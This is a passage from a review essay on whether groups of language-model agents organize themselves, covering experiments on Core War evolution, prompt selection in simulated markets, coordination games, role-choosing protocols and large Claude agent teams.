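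Without notes and tools, a lone agent reached only 1,601 cycles, so the written records helped. The group of four agents also beat the best of four separate agents on all three problems Qu and colleagues compared. However, the group submitted 596 attempts on the processor problem, while a lone agent submitted only 56. If each of the four separate agents submitted about 56, they made about 224 attempts in total, fewer than half as many as the group. Some of the group's advantage may have come from continuing to search after a lone agent would have stopped.

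The improvement was cumulative, but it converged. The researchers let the run continue until progress stopped, by which time all four agents had reached 1,103 cycles. This happened even though the software told an agent to try something fundamentally different after five attempts without improvement. Convergence is probably unavoidable when the goal is fixed.

Competition could remove the fixed goal. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a project with Sakana AI, used GPT-4.1 mini to evolve programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which programs share a computer's memory and try to crash each other. In each round, the model repeatedly rewrote programs to find one that did well against all previous champions. The winner joined the opponents for the next round. Selection was partly internal because the process created its own opponents, but the researchers set the rules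 and past champions did not evolve.

Programs that were each evolved against a single human-written opponent became narrow specialists. Together, 294 of them beat or tied with 96% of the human-written programs, but each one alone beat or tied with only 28% on average. When programs were instead evolved against a growing list of champions, they did better over successive rounds against human-written programs they had never faced.

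Their behaviour also became more alike across 96 independent runs and changed less from round to round. The source code stayed as varied as before, so differently written programs were performing similarly. Kumar and colleagues point out that part of the slowdown occurs because each new opponent makes up a smaller share of a program's competition. The second opponent makes up half, but the twentieth only 5%. This does not explain why separate runs became more alike, but that convergence was weak, and the researchers could detect it only by combining many runs.

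Shortening the list of opponents would keep the competition changing, but it might not produce anything new. When programs had to beat only the latest champion, they more often formed cycles in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Keeping more past champions as opponents reduced the number of cycles by 77%. An observer who measured only change might mistake such a cycle for open-ended evolution.

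### How separation preserves variety

Selection depends on variety but tends to reduce it. Kumar and colleagues slowed this loss by grouping programs by how much memory they used and how many processes they started, and letting each compete only within its group. When they put all programs into one group, the search produced worse programs, especially in later rounds. A weak program may be one change away from a strong one, and competition among all programs would eliminate it too early.

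Limiting who can copy whom has a similar effect. In *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models*, Nisioti, Risi and colleagues (2024) had six agents play Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine items, such as fire and water to make steam, to discover new ones, up to a total of 720. In one condition, every agent saw what all the others made. In the other, the agents worked in three pairs and occasionally visited another pair. The partly connected groups discovered more items.

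Suppose wool requires both scissors and a sheep, and each takes a long series of steps to make. If everyone follows the first agent to make progress, the whole group may pursue scissors and never make a sheep. If three pairs of agents each choose one of the two paths at random, there is a 75% chance that each path is chosen by at least one pair. A visit between pairs can then bring the results together. If the pairs never met, they would also preserve variety, but nobody could combine the scissors with the sheep.

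The advantage appeared only when the researchers assumed that agents copied their neighbours perfectly. Without this assumption, the models often took a while to make an item that a neighbour had already discovered. The experiment also had no selection among agents, so it shows how to preserve variety but not how selection would use it. *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (2026) studies routing in the same game, with sharing rules that can respond to the state of the group.

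### The same population with and without selection

Only one of these experiments, *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), also ran the same kind of population without selection. It gave 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents a difficult arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts. Each started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined them 500 for a wrong answer, and the other charged one unit for every token they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, its replacement received a rewritten copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. The neutral condition had no money, and each round the researchers replaced two random agents with rewritten copies of random others.

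The agents never learned the rules or their results, and neither did the model that rewrote the prompts, so no agent could plan for the market. The table gives averages over ten runs per condition.

| | Market that fines errors | Market that charges for tokens | No selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first and last round | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first and last round | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |
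| Original 20 lineages that survived | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Share of agents from the largest lineage | 47% | 93% | 32% |

Selection clearly changed the populations. Where errors were expensive, prompts came to recommend working step by step and checking the result. Where tokens were expensive, prompts came to tell the model to write as little as possible. This selection for brevity also made accuracy collapse, although nothing in that market penalized accuracy, because the model needs to write out its working to get such problems right.

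In the neutral condition, accuracy rose by 29 percentage points without selection, about half the rise in the market that fined errors. The 29-point rise was not statistically significant after Pilgrim and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, but the model may tend to make prompts more thorough whenever it rewrites them. In an experiment without a neutral condition, such as the donor game, any such improvement would look like an effect of selection. The market for tokens provides the clearest evidence that selection has an effect, because selection there reversed the change that rewriting alone seemed to produce.

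Selection also narrowed the population most. In eight of the ten runs with selection, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened without selection. Faster replacement cannot explain this, since about two agents were replaced per round both with and without selection. The loss of lineages would matter if the market began to fine errors, because most prompts recommending careful work would be gone.

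Selection made these populations better at surviving in their market, but it did not make them inventive. The agents could not read or use each other's work, and the winning prompts called for things the model already knew how to do. CORAL's agents did build on each other's work, but they always had a meaningful score. Showing them randomly shuffled scores would reveal how much of their progress depended on selection and how much they could achieve by reading one another's notes and judging for themselves.

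## Does the organization come from the interaction or from the model?

The agents in the market experiment became more accurate even without selection, perhaps because of a tendency of the model. Tendencies learned in training could also explain organization. The twenty agents that share a notebook might appoint an editor because they can no longer find what they need in it, or because their model's training data describes thousands of publications that had editors.

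### The objection from training

The objection runs as follows:

- Language models have learned from an enormous amount of text about towns, laws, churches and committees.
- A model continues a text in a way that its training makes likely. If the prompt describes a town hall and gives the agent a job, a likely continuation includes proposals, votes and speeches.
- A constitution that a model recalls can look just like one that agents worked out between them.
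- A constitution, a creed or a list of roles is therefore not evidence that the agents organized themselves.

This argument is largely right about documents. Models' training data includes writing about institutions, and there is good evidence that prompts influence what agents do. TerraLingua's agents wrote less than half as many artifacts without the motivational text, and on Moltbook, owners and platform instructions shaped much of what agents posted. The model matters too, since Emergence AI's towns had the same rules but different models, and they turned out very differently.

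*LLM Collectives Self-Organize to Solve Problems Following Hallmarks of Biological Collective Intelligence* unintentionally supports the objection. The researchers prompted a language model to simulate a conference of experts on a mathematical problem that direct prompting had failed to solve. The simulated experts divided the work without being told to, and those who found an error tended to work in the relevant field. They also fell into a sequence of detecting an error, confirming it, repairing it and validating the repair. As they approached agreement, the entropy of the next step fell from 2.27 bits, equivalent to a choice among about five equally likely steps, to 0.25 bits, which leaves hardly any choice.

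The study treats these patterns as hallmarks of collective intelligence. But if a model can produce them by simulating a conference, finding them in a transcript does not show that independent agents organized themselves.

Interaction still contributes something to the organization. A model may have learned from training what an editor does, but not which of twenty identical agents should be the editor this week. If one agent takes the job and the others leave it alone, the others have probably responded to something they read. Similarly, the agents that each had half of a calculation could already multiply, but neither could finish without the other's number. The objection is therefore strong against claims about what agents write, but much weaker against claims about how they divide work or use each other's results.

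### Habit and situation together

Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, argue that a group's behaviour comes from both its agents' learned habits and their interaction. They draw on a long debate in psychology about whether people's behaviour depends more on their character or their situation. An agent's "character" is what training put into its weights, and its situation is what is currently in its context, including messages from other agents. Interaction leaves the weights fixed, so it does not teach agents lasting new habits, but it can still produce new behaviour in the group.

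In their notation, an agent's next state is

*h*′ = *f*(*e*, *d*)

where *e* is what the agent observes of its environment and *d* is what it receives from the other agents. What it receives depends in turn on the current states of all the agents. With fixed weights, training largely determines *f*, but an experimenter can change *d*. If a pattern survives when *d* contains nothing about the others, the agents did not need to interact to produce it. If it disappears, they did, but they may also have needed a model with the right habits.

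Suppose an observer runs the notebook with two models and looks for a lasting division between indexers and writers. With model A, this division appears in 10% of groups whose agents cannot read each other's entries and in 90% of groups whose agents can. With model B, the figures are 10% and 20%. Interaction adds 80 percentage points with model A and 10 with model B, so it does not account for a fixed share of the organization.

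Ferrarotti and colleagues also answer the claim that similar training makes all models behave alike. They argue that if this were unavoidable, experiments would not have found such a range of conventions, polarization and coordination. This is a good reply to the view that the model determines everything, though some of the variety could come from chance. One of their examples is weaker than they suggest, because the collective bias in the naming game appeared even in single agents with the right history. They mainly propose a research programme, and they call for benchmarks that would separate the effects of training from those of the situation.

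Krakauer and colleagues set a higher standard for calling something emergent. They write about the abilities of single models, but their argument also applies to populations. A quartz crystal produces a voltage under pressure, although nobody designed or trained its atoms to do so. An engineered system may have useful large-scale properties too, but people rarely call these emergent if they were the aim of the design. A model that writes a constitution after learning from many others is closer to the engineered system than to the crystal. Krakauer and colleagues argue that claims of emergence become weaker the more information about the world language contains.

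They do not exclude systems whose parts have learned or evolved. Their examples of emergence include flocks of birds, in which each bird keeps its distance, matches its neighbours' direction and stays close to the group. An observer needs to identify such local rules as well as the pattern they produce. In the notebook, the rule might be that an agent starts indexing when it finds unfiled pages and sees nobody else filing them. If this rule predicted how many indexers new groups would have, the case for emergence would be good, even though every agent had learned in training what an index is.

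The naming game comes closest to meeting this standard, because the responses of single agents were enough to predict how whole populations behaved. No comparable rule explains the constitutions in Emergence AI's towns or the religions on Moltbook.

### Experiments that separate habit from interaction

Five changes to an experiment can help to separate the two explanations.

| Change | Result that points to the model | Result that points to interaction |
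|---|---|---|
| One model writes the whole history alone | It produces the same patterns | The real groups show patterns that its text lacks |
| Agents cannot see each other | The pattern still appears | The pattern disappears |
| Agents receive messages from other groups | Their roles still fit together | Their roles no longer fit together |
| The task is arbitrary and absent from the training data | Organization disappears | Organization still appears |
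| The group starts again many times | The same details recur | The details depend on early events |

None of these is decisive alone. A single model that writes a hundred days of notebook entries for twenty fictional agents has access to every agent's information, so it may describe a more orderly society than real agents could create. The comparison with real agents is more useful if it includes failures, such as two agents doing the same work because neither has seen the other's entry.

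Hiding the agents from each other also gives them less to read, which can change their behaviour for reasons unrelated to interaction, as it may have in TerraLingua. Shuffling partners avoids this problem. Each agent in the notebook could read entries written on the same day in another run. The amount and style of the text would stay the same, but no agent could respond to the author of what it read. If each group still had one editor, mutual adjustment would not be the cause.

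An arbitrary task makes it less likely that agents are repeating a known solution. However, rewording a task may not be enough, since most models recognized the naming game as a coordination game from its description. A failure to organize is also ambiguous, because the agents may find the task too hard.

Repeated runs are most informative when the observer knows what independent agents would do. Suppose groups of twenty agents have three indexers on average. If each agent independently had a 15% chance of indexing, a group would have exactly three indexers only 24% of the time, and none 4% of the time. If nearly every group has exactly three, the agents must be responding to each other or to something else that assigns the roles. The observer would have to rule out, for example, that agents 1, 2 and 3 always volunteer because of their numbers.

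### Ten agents and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) used a task in which identical agents usually fail. In the main experiment, ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and their guesses must add up to a hidden target. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They cannot communicate or see each other's guesses, and do not know how many others there are.

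Suppose ten agents each guess a number, and their guesses must add up to 137. If they all follow the same strategy, they may all guess 13, for a total of 130, then all guess 14, for a total of 140, and keep switching between the two. To reach 137, they need to make different guesses, such as seven guesses of 14 and three of 13.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The plain prompt contained an explanation of the game and a recommendation to guess the midpoint of the remaining range. The second added a persona, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third included a persona and instructions to think about what others might guess and to complement them.

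To find out whether a group was more than a collection of individuals, Riedl looked for *synergy*, information that several agents provide only in combination. Imagine two agents that each guess high or low at random, and suppose that the next result depends only on whether their guesses match. One agent's guess reveals nothing about the result, but both together reveal it completely. One of Riedl's measures compares the group with its members:

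*S* = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁)

Here *V* is the group's error, and *X*ₖ is the difference between agent *k*'s guess and an equal share of the target. *I* measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. If *S* is positive, the group's current error provides more information about its next error than the individual guesses do when the information from each is added up.

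Such measures can be positive by chance, so Riedl compared them with shuffled data. One shuffle swapped guesses between agents within a round, which removed any stable differences between the agents. Another rearranged short blocks of rounds to disrupt how behaviour developed over time. Riedl also used a baseline of simulated agents that each searched for the number while ignoring the others.

Groups showed signs of synergy with all three prompts on the main tests, but this evidence is fragile. Only about 3.5% of individual groups had a value of *S* that was significant at the 5% level, no more than chance would produce, so the positive result depends on combining many groups. Another test measured how well two agents' guesses jointly predicted their next guesses. On this test, 32% of groups passed, but only 18% of those Riedl had told to think about others did.

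The choice of baseline could reverse the result. Riedl repeated the test of pairs with guesses sorted into three levels instead of two. Only the groups told to think about others showed synergy when the baseline was simulated agents, but only the groups with the other two prompts showed it after a correction for steady trends over time. Riedl considers the comparison with simulated agents stricter, and attributes the first groups' failure to show synergy under the trend correction to sparse data.

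The groups differed more clearly when Riedl used the guesses of three agents to predict the group's next error, which worked only in the groups told to think about others. But three agents' guesses predicted the error hardly better than those of the best pair among them, so the agents seem to have become better aligned without forming an elaborate division of labour. Personas made stable differences between agents more common, and the instruction to think about others made them more common still.

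None of this significantly changed how often GPT-4.1 groups found the target. Riedl also ran 100 groups per prompt with each of four other models, which succeeded at these rates:

| Model | Plain prompt | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

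Personas probably helped Qwen3 and Gemini, but thinking about others did not clearly help further. Qwen3 agents sometimes reasoned in circles. For example, when 8 had been too low and 9 too high, an agent might look for a mistake in the rules without realizing that the others' guesses had changed. Riedl had to add a line telling Qwen3 agents to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering.

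In the experiment, the same model produced differently organized groups, so the model alone does not determine the outcome. But the conditions differed in their prompts, and agents coordinated most when the researcher prompted them to consider each other's roles and complement the group. Part of the organization therefore came from the researcher.

The personas are more interesting because they did not tell agents how to divide the task. Riedl found no sign that particular personas, or more varied groups of them, affected performance. An arbitrary difference may be enough to stop otherwise identical agents from all making the same move. To test whether agents then build on this difference by responding to their own group, Riedl could give them feedback recorded from another group. The shuffles cannot test this because they rearranged the data after the agents had finished.

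### Choosing roles in a fixed order

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compared teams that chose their own roles with teams that had a coordinator. The study included about 25,000 task runs with eight models and teams of 4 to 256 agents. The tasks were synthetic and ranged from a security review to conflicts between a company's chief executive, lawyers and finance director. Another language model graded each solution from 1 to 4 on each of four criteria: accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical use. Dochkina divided the sum of the four grades by 16, so scores range from 0.25 to 1.

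Dochkina tested eight ways of coordinating but gives detailed results for only four:

| Protocol | How agents get their roles | Pilot: 8 GPT-4.1-mini agents | Later test: 16 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent assigns roles, and the others work in parallel | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Sequential | Agents take turns in a fixed order, see all earlier work and choose a role | 0.724 | 0.875 |
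| Broadcast | All agents announce their intentions, then decide | 0.510 | – |
| Shared | All agents decide at once, knowing only the roles from earlier tasks | 0.503 | – |

Sequential teams scored 14% higher than teams with a coordinator when using Claude, and about 12% higher when using DeepSeek v3.2 or GLM-5. In the pilot, sequential teams scored 44% higher than teams whose agents all decided at once.

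The designer fixed the order in the most successful protocol, and in the pilot the two protocols without a coordinator or a fixed order did worst. Agents that decide at the same time cannot see that another agent has just taken the same role. These results therefore do not show that teams do best without a designer. Dochkina accepts this and describes the best arrangement as a hybrid of outside structure and free choice.

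It is less clear that choosing roles caused the 14% advantage. Sequential agents could read everything their predecessors had written, while agents with a coordinator worked in parallel. Assigning roles in advance to agents that still take turns would separate the two effects. Dochkina also did not test a single agent that revised its own draft 16 times, which would be a useful comparison because it too would see all the earlier work. If it scored as high as the team, the team's roles would be unnecessary, like those of the simulated experts at the mathematical conference.

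Dochkina presents the 5,006 different role names produced by teams of eight agents as evidence that agents invent roles. This evidence is weak, because a model can easily make up a new title for each task, and teams of 64 agents produced only four more names. The agents also chose new roles for every task, so the division of labour was temporary. Some agents chose not to contribute after reading what others had done, which is more convincing evidence that they responded to their team. Claude agents abstained 8.6% of the time, compared with 0.8% for GLM-5 agents.

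Dochkina concludes that only strong models benefit from organizing themselves. In a separate comparison with eight agents, letting agents choose their roles instead of fixing them raised Claude's score from 0.574 to 0.594 but lowered GLM-5's from 0.574 to 0.519. This fits Riedl's finding that the smallest model had the most trouble coordinating. However, a capability threshold based on two models is uncertain, and GLM-5 benefited from choosing roles in the sequential protocol. Whether choosing roles helps may therefore depend as much on what agents can see as on how capable they are.

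Adding agents did not help either. On simple tasks, teams of 64 scored 0.964 and teams of 256 scored 0.967, with about 45% of the agents idle in the larger teams. The scores were already close to the maximum, so harder tasks might give a different result. A language model assigned all the scores, and Dochkina acknowledges that such a judge may favour longer answers.

### Agents with a job to do

People set the goals for Anthropic's agent teams, which had far more structure than Dochkina's. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), the researcher Tianyi Peng tested whether Claude could turn the theorem's proof into a form that a computer can check. Claude agents worked largely autonomously for 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. They shared a plan that closely followed Andrew Wiles's original proof, and Anthropic reports that plain-language descriptions of each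 theorem let them find and reuse earlier results. The human director did not need to manage every step because the plan and the proof checker guided the work.

Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, likewise chose the goal and let 16 agents work on shared code without active human intervention. They produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel. The compiler is much stronger evidence of useful joint work than a constitution, because it has to run. But it does not show that the agents would have organized themselves around a goal of their own.

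In November 2026, Anthropic repeated the work on Fermat's theorem with 1,000 agents that used general tools and a shared database (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). They finished in 30 hours. *1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that one agent led 999 assistants and that no human directed them. So an agent can direct a large team, but this team still had a leader and a goal from outside. The shorter time doesn't show that the team was better organized, because it was also much larger and used a newer model.

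Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with clear requests and results, but struggle when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Still, working agents sometimes coordinate without anyone planning it, as roughly 1,200 agents did on the improvised message board during OpenAI's evaluations. Those agents may have learned how to cooperate in training, but they were supposed to work alone, so they were probably not responding to an invitation to act out a society.
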